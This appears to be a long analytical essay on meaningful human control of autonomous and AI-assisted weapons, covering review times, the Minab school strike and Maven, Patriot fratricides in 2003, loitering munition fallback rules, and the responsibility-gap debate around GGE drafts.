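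A minimum time can help show that control was absent. An inspector can list what a reviewer has to check, time trained people doing it carefully, and compare their times with the recorded approval times. Suppose the fastest careful reviewer needs four minutes to open the file, compare two sources and look at the latest image. An officer who approved the target in 20 seconds did not do those things. Before concluding that nobody did, the inspector has to account for any earlier work by other people that the officer could properly rely on.

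Ample time proves much less, because a 15-minute record looks the same whether the officer studied the file, left it open and walked away, or spent all 15 minutes establishing that the target was male.

A single minimum decision time for all weapons would be a mistake. As Singapore objected, some air defence threats leave only seconds to respond, so a 15-minute minimum would prevent any defence against them. Fifteen minutes may be far too short for a decision to bomb a family home. A fixed minimum would also encourage people to wait until the time is up and then approve.

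A better rule would set two limits for each type of target, a minimum time for the review and a maximum age for the information. In the example of the house, the information is good for 31 minutes. If a reviewer starts with a live picture and takes 15 minutes, 16 minutes remain for the strike. An aircraft 40 minutes away can't use that approval unless someone looks at the house again before the attack.

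## What must the person know?

Anyone who approves an attack needs to know how the system behaves and when it fails, the current state of the target and its surroundings, and what the law requires. Knowing two of these well doesn't make up for a gap in the third. An officer who knows the law and the software well can still approve a strike on a school if the only photograph in the file is seven years old.

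The person has to know how well the system works in the specific conditions where they are using it. Maven, the American targeting platform, includes software that picks out objects in images. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeats, its accuracy was roughly 60%, against 84% for human analysts, and fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. An officer who knew only the average would have expected at least twice the accuracy Maven actually had on a foggy day. The software may well have improved since then.

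An officer who knows the law knows which facts to look for and what to do when they are missing. Human Rights Watch explains, for example, that an attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target. Under Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty the United States has not ratified, an attacker must presume in case of doubt that a school is civilian, but this protects a school only if someone has a doubt.

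### The four words that went missing

Until the final hours of the September 2026 talks, the GGE's draft required autonomous weapons to have four properties, which mean roughly the following.

- Predictable: users can tell in advance what the weapon will do in given circumstances.
- Reliable: the weapon performs as intended, with few failures.
- Traceable: investigators can reconstruct which data, settings and human decisions led to a strike.
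- Explainable: the people responsible can understand why the system picked one object and not another.

A weapon can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a drone that attacks every tractor it sees is predictable, but it is not a reliable way to hit tanks.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the words out. Russia complained that it didn't know how states would apply them, and no accepted measure exists for "adequately explainable". Existing law requires that people be able to direct a weapon at a lawful target and limit its effects, but it doesn't require the weapon to be explainable. Requiring explainability may also reduce accuracy. Suppose one recognition program mistakes 1 civilian lorry in 1,000 for a military one but its choices can't be explained, while another gives clear reasons but gets 10 in 1,000 wrong. A rule that forced commanders to use the second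 program would kill more civilians, which is the kind of result Crootof wanted the law to prevent.

The ICRC had urged states in August to keep the four requirements. It argued that these, together with the draft's ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, turned the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks into something states could apply. It also wanted to keep the duty to test weapons in "realistic and variable operational environments". Human Rights Watch had called the four characteristics essential to making human control meaningful.

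The argument for removal works best against explainability, so states could have dropped or softened that word and kept the other three. The argument doesn't work against reliability, because anyone who prefers an unexplainable program for its accuracy is relying on a measured error rate. Predictability is equally hard to give up because, as Pakistan had pointed out, judging a weapon's effects depends on it. Traceability doesn't help a commander decide whether to approve a strike, but without it the next commander won't learn why the last strike went wrong.

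The remaining requirement, that people be able to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects, is a demand on the user, and a state might claim to have met it with a training course. The text also no longer refers to design and development, as Human Rights Watch noted, so it puts less pressure on engineers to build something a user could understand.

Governments can still impose stricter rules on themselves, but those rules also need enforcement. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October report by the US Congress's watchdog. Officials told the watchdog that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines. The projects it surveyed included weapons with target recognition.

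### Do explanations help people catch errors?

The dispute about explainability matters less if explanations don't change what people do. One reason they may not is automation bias, which already appeared in the experiments on time pressure.

The largest experiment on automation bias in a national security setting is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. (Horowitz also worked with Scharre on the three-part definition.) About 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After answering, some received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn examined how the rate of switching varied with participants' knowledge and experience of AI.

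People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to defer to it, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers are similar, a brief introduction to a targeting system could make them trust it more without making them any better at spotting its mistakes.

This result is also dated, because the paper first circulated in 2023, when far fewer people used AI. A population that now uses chatbots at work may be at a different point on the curve. The participants were also members of the public, and no lives were at stake.

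Studies of explanations give little evidence that showing reviewers a model's reasons makes them more alert to its errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital clinicians in their own field, using written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without help. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also marked the parts of the image behind its prediction, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, which was not significantly different from the drop without the markings.

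In a newer experiment, described in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

Explanations do sometimes help people catch an AI's errors. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Participants caught more errors when an explanation made the AI's answer easier to check than the maze was to solve. But they could follow the proposed route through the maze and see it run into a wall. Someone reviewing a target can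 often compare the explanation only with the file it came from.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, has identified 157 of the dead, according to a reconstruction by AP (2026). They include 123 children, all 13 or younger, and 26 members of staff. Teachers had just phoned parents to ask them to collect their children because bombs were falling on Tehran.

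*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation into the strike on the school, based on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. The sky was clear, so the software's performance in fog was not a factor. The building had once been part of the Revolutionary Guard base next door, and American databases still listed it as military. Commercial satellite images suggest that walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

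Of the warnings that press reports call ignored, the only one they describe in detail is better described as missed. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, reports that the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the entry, and the imagery they used was seven years old. An American official told AP that the people who develop targets did not know the building was a school.

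Maven received the site along with other candidates and returned it as a recommended target for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though Torpey notes that it is unclear why they did. So there was a false belief about the software as well as one about the building, and the two reinforced each other. A reviewer who wrongly assumed that Maven was checking the age of its data had less reason to check it before approving the target.

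This is how a person can confidently approve a strike based on false information. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that without comparing new and old satellite photos, people with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military. This explains the mistake more than it excuses it, because the law requires verification even when a reviewer suspects nothing. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

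Other people might have raised the doubt. The number of Defense Department staff working to reduce civilian harm had fallen by about 90%, to fewer than 20, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site before launch. Wes Bryant, who used to work in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told AP that colleagues already knew the lists of protected sites were out of date, and that cuts to the office stopped work on updating them.

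Palantir denies responsibility for the data that goes into Maven and for spotting gaps in the intelligence, according to Torpey, and says nothing indicates that its software failed. After the strike, it added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that such platforms can flag how recent their data are and prompt further checks, so the use of old data, if confirmed, was a preventable failure of configuration. The public evidence doesn't show whether Maven could already have warned its users but nobody had set it up to do so, or whether the military had bought a system that couldn't. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that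 prevent civilian harm and so don't get them.

Blaming AI alone would also ignore a long record of similar mistakes. Lewis said that civilian casualties, in his experience, "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, with no AI on board, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. With software like Maven, one unchallenged assumption can affect more targets in less time.

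### What officials have found, and what is still unknown

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, although officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. President Trump has said both that Iran was responsible and that nobody may ever know.

The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran released the only published official inquiry on 17 September. According to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding.

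The Reuters story *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, published in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the Americans relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site and didn't adequately verify it. The mission thought this was worse than negligence, because the United States struck the building "while being aware of a substantial risk" that it was civilian.

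That is hard to reconcile with the official who told AP that target developers didn't know about the school. Both accounts could be true if the awareness meant knowing that nobody had checked the site recently. A person can be reckless about a fact without knowing it. But the public record doesn't identify who approved the strike or what was on their screen.

It is also unclear whether Central Command carried out target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. If staff did vet the target, they still missed the school, which would be more troubling than skipping the check. The Decoder also reports that Anthropic's language model Claude was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. It is not publicly known whether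 Claude had any role in selecting this one.

### Why the system's own file is not enough

The Washington Institute argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. In the Minab case, as far as anyone has reported, nothing in the file would have given them a reason to. The label matched the old imagery, so a reviewer who spent an hour on them instead of a minute would still have found no discrepancy between them.

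When a system draws its recommendation and the supporting evidence from the same database, the two will match whether the database is right or wrong, so a reviewer can't use the match to check the database. The reviewer needs evidence that would probably look different if the database entry were false.

In a hypothetical example, a list of 1,000 targets contains 20 that have become civilian since the last update. An analyst who compares each entry with a current satellite image notices 90% of these changes and wrongly doubts 5% of the valid targets. A second database would work as well as the image if all its entries had been compiled independently, but 80% of them were copied from the first database.

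| Check on every target | Civilian sites caught | Civilian sites missed | Valid targets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second look at the same file | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Second database, mostly copied | about 4 | about 16 | about 10 |
| Current satellite image | 18 | 2 | 49 |

Before any check, the chance that a given target is civilian is 2%. Rereading the same file, however carefully, leaves it at 2%, though the officer will probably feel more certain. A clean result from the satellite image lowers it to about 0.2%, because 2 of the 933 targets that pass are civilian. The image also lets officers concentrate on the 67 flagged targets. At two hours each, these take 134 staff hours, compared with 2,000 for the whole list.

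The row for the copied database is the most worrying because it looks like confirmation. A second human reviewer can have the same weakness, as the repeated reviews of the Minab building suggest, and so can a report written by a person. *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China* (Walker, 2026) describes an analysis that a person based on false claims from an AI model. According to Torpey, a chatbot had invented a cargo of nuclear weapon components on a Chinese-flagged ship bound for Iran. Anyone who took the analyst's report as human confirmation of the chatbot's claim would have counted the same error twice.

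A check can be independent even if software does it. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a human. This would probably have been enough for Minab. Such a check is useful because errors in the map and the database have different causes.

Checks inside the system still have some value. Software can find two records that contradict each other, and a plain label reading "image seven years old" might have prompted someone at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa to ask for a new one. But a date shows only that the evidence is old, and analyzing an old photograph cannot reveal a playground built later. Palantir's new features have the same limit. They can compare the records they receive, but they cannot check those records against a note in an unconnected tool.

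No source is perfectly independent, and an enemy who learns of the map check will label barracks as schools. These are reasons to treat a mismatch as a prompt for a closer look instead of an automatic veto, and to prefer sources the enemy can't easily edit, such as fresh imagery. A reviewer can test any proposed source by asking whether it would have shown something different if the database had been wrong, as the school's website would have but another copy of the target file would not.

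Independent information also has to reach the person before the approval. The American military had the right answer in 2019, written by its own analyst, but stored it where the people building the target list couldn't see it. That would have satisfied a rule that only required such information to exist.

Knowing how the system fails also requires outside evidence. An error rate comes from comparing what the system reported with what was there, which after a strike means finding out who and what the weapon hit. Lewis considers the lack of such checks the biggest risk, ahead of whether a human or a machine makes the decision. Without them, he said, a military can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

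## Can the person still stop it?

A person can stop a weapon only if five conditions hold at once. A channel must carry the stop order to the weapon, the person must have the authority to use it, and the order must take effect before the harm occurs. The weapon must also have a safe state to fall back to, and the consequences of refusing must be tolerable.

Suppose an operator has launched a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles an area until it finds a target. It is searching for military lorries when a school bus drives into the area. In each row of the table, four conditions hold and one is missing.

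| Missing condition | Why the bus is still in danger |
|---|---|
| Channel | The enemy is jamming the radio link, so the stop order never arrives |
| Authority | Only headquarters may call off an attack, and nobody there answers |
| Effect in time | The munition needs eight seconds to break off and will hit the bus in five |
| Safe state | The munition can't land or disarm itself, so it comes down beside the bus with a live warhead |
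| Tolerable cost | The munition is all that protects the operator's unit from an approaching column, so the operator doesn't send the order |

An operator can stop an attack only if there is time to notice the problem, decide what to do and send the order, and for the weapon to respond. If noticing takes 20 seconds, deciding takes 25, and sending the order and the weapon's response together take 5, the operator can stop an attack that lasts a minute but not one that lasts ten seconds. A faster stop button would save at most 5 of those 50 seconds, because noticing and deciding take up the other 45.

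### What silence means

The American Patriot air defence system has two operating modes. Hawley (2017) describes them in *Patriot Wars*, drawing on more than 35 years' experience as an army psychologist and air defence specialist. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. In either mode, an operator can still abort the missile in flight.

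If the operator doesn't answer, Patriot therefore holds fire in semi-automatic mode but fires in automatic mode. This matters when an operator is distracted, cut off or undecided. Suppose operators fail to answer one time in ten and are always right when they do answer. In semi-automatic mode, a tenth of the enemy's missiles get through. In automatic mode, Patriot fires at all of them, but also at a tenth of the friendly aircraft it has mistaken for missiles.

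Which mistake is worse depends on what is in the sky. Patriot's automatic mode used logic from Safeguard, which the United States built to meet the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Hawley accepts such a mode against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm human operators. But Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, it was a poor choice to let Patriot fire unless an operator stopped it.

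### The Tornado

On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile destroyed an RAF Tornado over Kuwait and killed its pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the RAF's Board of Inquiry found.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent towards base. Their screen showed the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

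The Patriot crew lacked nearly all the information that could have led them to refuse. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery could have queried a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but it had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they had no wider picture of the airspace. The Patriot computer's criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, instead of only the ones Iraq might have, and a descending Tornado met those criteria.

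Even so, holding fire would probably have saved the aircraft. The board concluded that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting must also have looked dangerous, since a real anti-radiation missile would have hit the battery. US Central Command's own investigation found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

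The public accounts don't settle which mode the battery was in. The British summary says the crew launched the missile, which suggests that somebody approved it. But Hawley blames the army's reliance on automatic mode for this shootdown and the next one, and the Defense Science Board calls the operating protocol "largely automatic". If the battery was in automatic mode, someone would have had to halt the engagement, because waiting would not have stopped it.

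The board made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's identification equipment fails and closer coordination over the use of airspace. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should complete an identification check with a controller after take-off, and that cockpit warnings should cover every kind of failure. These measures make a false alarm less likely. The Defense Science Board wanted to change the operators' role too. It called for a protocol that gives them more oversight and control of Patriot's major actions, with new software, displays and training to support it.

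### The F/A-18

Two days after the Tornado was shot down, another Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16, and the F-16's pilot fired on the battery. On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

By then, Hawley writes, commanders had added a safeguard by leaving the batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody had taken a second look. Then radar interference produced a false track, which Patriot reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But only standby had been keeping the batteries from firing, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

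On standby, the weapon would in effect not fire unless someone acted, so the order to make ready worked as an approval. According to Hawley, the director either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. The director had a working channel, full authority and a safe state, but gave up the last of these by mistake.

Central Command's summary gives a different account. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre each mistook the aircraft itself for a missile. Their matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The two versions of the order may describe the same event, since Hawley calls the instruction to make ready "tantamount to an order to engage". But the accounts still differ on whether the operators were tracking an aircraft or a phantom.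 Hawley later led the army's work on operator vigilance, but the summary is based on the formal investigation. The summary doesn't explain why the operators made their mistake. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the investigation also found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but gives no details.

The operators could still have aborted the missile in flight. An army board thought the crew had enough evidence to do so and recommended reprimanding the tactical director. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight, since the crews had done what the army trained them to do. Central Command said it would not discipline anyone.

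The Air Force then barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller authorised each shot. This protected aircraft, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. No Patriot fired again during the invasion, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

Requiring approval for anything that might be an aircraft, while letting Patriot fire automatically at ballistic missiles, would not have saved the F/A-18, because Patriot had classified its track as a ballistic missile and the batteries were in automatic mode for those. A default that depends on the type of target is only as reliable as the machine's classification. Commanders could instead base the default on something they establish themselves, such as whether they have closed the airspace to friendly aircraft.

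### What armed forces have come to accept

Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that Patriot is typical, and that decades of using such systems have already lowered the standard for human control. They catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated, and traced each system's upgrades. They recorded how fast each system responds and how many targets it can track or engage at once, as rough measures of how much control a person could have. Then they examined four systems that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft, including Patriot and the system aboard the *Vincennes*.

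Bode and Watts found that operators moved from active control to supervision as machines took over more tasks, and that in some situations operators have only a few seconds to use a veto. States accepted this without debating it. Bode and Watts call the result an emerging norm, an unspoken understanding of what counts as an appropriate human role, and they think it undercuts the standard that diplomats are trying to write in Geneva.

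The way governments and campaigners talk about air defence gives this some support. Since 1987 American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before ballistic missile defences use lethal force, but nobody has defined the phrase. Hawley says people in the field think little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" meets a similar requirement. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote in 2020 that Israel's Iron Dome and the Phalanx, an automatic gun that protects ships, seemed to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control.

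The Campaign had reasons for that, though. These systems work within tight parameters, fire at munitions instead of people, and give the operator an override. Accepting a smaller human role under those conditions may be a sensible exception that doesn't affect the standard for other weapons. The evidence on operators is also thinner than the catalogue suggests. A list of technical features can show that machines became faster, but not what people did with them. The four case studies do show what people did, but Bode and Watts chose systems that had failed, so the cases can't show how often control fails. The cases also show different kinds of failure. The *Vincennes* crew trusted the machine too little, disregarding instruments that correctly showed the airliner's path.

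The argument is stronger if the same reduced role spreads to weapons that search for targets on the ground, such as the loitering munitions that Bode and Watts went on to study. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) records the technical details, development and use of 24 of these munitions from around the world. It accompanies the report *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023). In a June 2023 post for the ICRC's blog, Bode and Watts argued that loitering munitions set "problematic precedents" for human control and that states urgently need binding rules. Bode returned to emerging norms of human control in a 2025 paper for the Dutch think tank HCSS.

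A newer policy brief, *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, says that armed forces usually operate loitering munitions with human approval, but that some appear able to apply force without it. The GGE's September 2026 report takes account of that ability. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair understood the description of an autonomous weapon to depend on what a system "is capable of", regardless of its designers' intent or its main use. A munition that can switch between the two modes therefore falls under the description even if its crew always keeps it set to require approval. The rule is sensible because a crew can change the setting quickly, and outsiders may never find out.

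### When the link fails

On 8 January 2020 the crew of an Iranian Tor-M1 air defence system mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and fired two missiles at it, killing all 176 people on board. Bode and Watts report that the operator had sought authorisation from higher up the chain of command, but the request didn't get through because of jamming or heavy traffic on the network. The operator had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. An approval rule fails if the crew treats the lack of an answer as permission to fire. This crew had repeatedly heard that cruise missiles were on their way, and they fired without an answer.

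Links also fail without enemy interference. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a Navy F/A-18 that was about to land on its aircraft carrier, and narrowly missed a second one about a minute later. Both aircrew of the first jet ejected and survived. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the Navy's investigation found that people on the ship either ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The tactical data link had been dropping out for days, and the sailors on watch didn't know that their system for identifying friendly aircraft wasn't working.

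Drone pilots in Ukraine routinely lose contact with their drones because both sides jam the radio signals. Some pilots control their drones through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't affect. Others use terminal guidance, where the pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works, and software steers the drone towards it for the last stretch, even if the video feed cuts out. A person has still chosen the target, so terminal guidance alone doesn't make the drone an autonomous weapon, but nobody can call off the attack once the link is lost.

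How much this matters depends on how long the drone flies without a link and whether it can pick a new target. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, much like a missile that nobody can recall. But a drone that loses its link and keeps searching may attack a target no person has seen.

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS gave self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation as the fallback. The 1996 rules on landmines define similar terms. A self-destruct mechanism blows the munition up, a self-neutralising one makes it inoperable, and a self-deactivating munition stops working when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out. The draft doesn't specify what should trigger any of them, although the trigger largely determines how much protection they give. The table compares three rules for a hypothetical munition that can fly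 for 30 minutes and loses its link after four minutes.

| Rule | How long it can attack with nobody able to stop it | What jamming achieves |
|---|---|---|
| It disarms itself 30 minutes after launch | 26 minutes | Nothing |
| It disarms itself one minute after losing the link | 1 minute | It disables the munition |
| It may only finish an attack on a target the operator has already marked | About 18 seconds, if the target is 500 metres away | It prevents any new attack |

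The first rule protects civilians least. The second protects them far better, but armed forces have reason to dislike it, since one jammer could disarm every munition in the area. The third seems the best compromise for attacks on vehicles, but it works only if the software stays with the marked target. If the lorry disappears behind smoke and the drone locks on to a similar one, the drone has selected a target itself.

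Disarming isn't always safe either. A munition that destroys itself over a market may kill people, and one that stops working leaves explosives on the ground. For an air defence battery, disarming means ceasing fire, which leaves whatever it was protecting exposed.

### When nobody ever uses the veto

An operator who has reviewed 1,000 proposed attacks and never stopped one may be rubber-stamping them, or the system may rarely propose an attack that should be stopped. Whether a careful operator could plausibly have this record depends on how often the system is wrong. If a careful operator would stop a share q of the proposals, the chance that they would stop none of n independent proposals is (1 − q)^n.

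If a careful operator would stop one proposal in 20,000, the chance of no vetoes in 1,000 is about 95%, so a record with no vetoes is almost no evidence of whether the operator was checking. Lavender, by contrast, had an error rate of about 10%. If a careful officer would catch 80% of those errors, he or she would reject 8% of the names, and the chance of approving 50 in a row would be only about 1.5%. An officer with that record was probably not checking, or lacked the information or power to refuse.

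The error rate should be measured among the proposals that reach operators, because they don't get a proposal to attack every aircraft that flies past. Patriot made 11 engagements in that war, nine against enemy missiles and two that destroyed friendly aircraft, so it was wrong in 18% of the cases where it opened fire. Its operators needed to use their veto often, even though the system led to the loss of a friendly aircraft only twice in about 41,000 flights.

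If errors really are rare, an inspector can't learn much from the veto record and has to test the power to stop directly. In an exercise, the inspector can cut the link and see what the weapon does, time an abort from the first warning to the moment it takes effect, and ask the crew what will happen if they say nothing. The tactical director who ordered the launchers to "ready" might well have answered that last question wrongly. The inspector can also plant known errors among the proposals to see whether operators notice when they should refuse. Hawley reports that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in later tests of Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they hadn't trained for.

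## Does having someone to blame show that someone was in control?

Having someone to blame does not show that someone was in control. An army can name a responsible officer for every attack, including attacks the officer had no way to prevent. If the army names nobody, that is a bad sign, because nobody has to explain the attack. But naming an officer shows only that the army has assigned responsibility. Philosophers first worried about a different case, in which a machine does something terrible and there is nobody to blame.

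### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It detected the surrender and bombed them anyway, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would be charged with a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be charged when the aircraft does it.

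If the programmers warned the buyer that the machine could attack the wrong targets, the buyer accepted the risk. If the machine also learns from experience, it can make choices that its programmers could not predict or control. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons. But he argues that if a machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence but don't determine what it does, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish the officer for the machine's choice.

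The last candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer, and whose suffering would matter to us if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would itself be a soldier, so sending it to war in place of people would still put soldiers at risk.

Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for each death, because killing people when no one can be held responsible treats them like vermin. Sparrow's closest comparison for autonomous weapons is child soldiers, who can act on their own but are too young to bear full responsibility. Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

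The strength of the argument depends on how much the officer could control. It is strong when applied to a machine that forms its own reasons for killing, but much weaker for a drone confined to a small area for five minutes. Sparrow also accepts that requiring human approval avoids the problem for now. Even with that requirement, a fighter pilot may fire because software has marked an aircraft as hostile, and someone still has to be responsible for the marking.

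### Who could answer instead?

Schulzke replies in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. Existing criminal law covers part of the gap. Crootof (2016) writes in *War Torts* that a court could convict someone who deliberately programmed a weapon to commit a war crime, or who recklessly sent one into a city when it couldn't tell lawful targets from unlawful ones.

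Blame is hard to assign when nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. Commanders can be guilty of a subordinate's crime if they had effective control over the subordinate, knew or had reason to know of the crime, and failed to prevent or punish it. Crootof points out that a machine can't commit a crime or suffer punishment, and that a commander may have had no warning. Human Rights Watch (2015) asked whether one robot's unlawful act would put commanders on notice about every robot of the same model.

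Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility for autonomous weapons in advance, which they call "blank check" responsibility. This would fill the responsibility gap but break any connection between responsibility and control, because a general could accept responsibility for 500 drones without being able to influence any of them.

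Crootof instead proposes strict liability for states, meaning that a state pays for a violation by its autonomous weapon even if nobody was careless. States are already responsible for serious violations of IHL attributable to them, and they owe full reparation. Under strict liability, victims would not have to find the mistake in millions of lines of code. States would also have a reason to use a dangerous weapon less often, because being careful each time would not exempt them from paying. Crootof (2022), in an article also called *War Torts*, extends the proposal to civilian harm from lawful attacks.

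There is a precedent for payment without blame. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed when the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. It never admitted fault, and the Navy never publicly punished anyone.

Strict liability is the best of these replies for the victims, but a payment under it would not show whether anyone had been in control. Conversely, Crootof notes that an operator with good information, good training and a well-tested weapon could make a careful decision and the weapon could still cause a serious violation. The operator would have been in control as far as anyone could be, but a court would have nobody to convict.

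### What the drafts require

The fifth section of the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, on accountability, keeps the 2019 principle that responsibility can't pass to a machine, so states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions "at all times". States must ensure individual accountability, including by operating the weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control". They must also have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve IHL violations, and to act on the results.

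The draft recommends, using the word "should", the measures most likely to help the person who has to answer: understandable interfaces, guidance, and training in what the weapon's autonomous functions can and can't do. Like the rest of the draft, the section sets no time for a decision, and it doesn't say that this person must be able to refuse. The duty to investigate also covers only possible violations. If an operator's veto failed but the target was lawful, this section wouldn't require the state to find out why the veto failed.

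States weakened at least part of this section in September. On the 3rd, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair said that two late paragraphs now better reflected states' varying obligations under IHL. The second, probably the one on investigations, kept only its essence "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". Armenia was glad that the revised draft still included accountability and a responsible human chain of command. The following week, according to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, the chair listed measures on responsibility and accountability among the contents of the adopted report.

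Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement to the GGE in March, argued that meaningful accountability is possible only if there is meaningful human control. This is right if "meaningful" accountability means fair accountability. But an inspector then has to establish that someone had control before calling the accountability meaningful, so can't use the accountability as evidence of control.

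### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite danger to Sparrow's. The nearest human operator of a highly automated system may take the blame for what it did, despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

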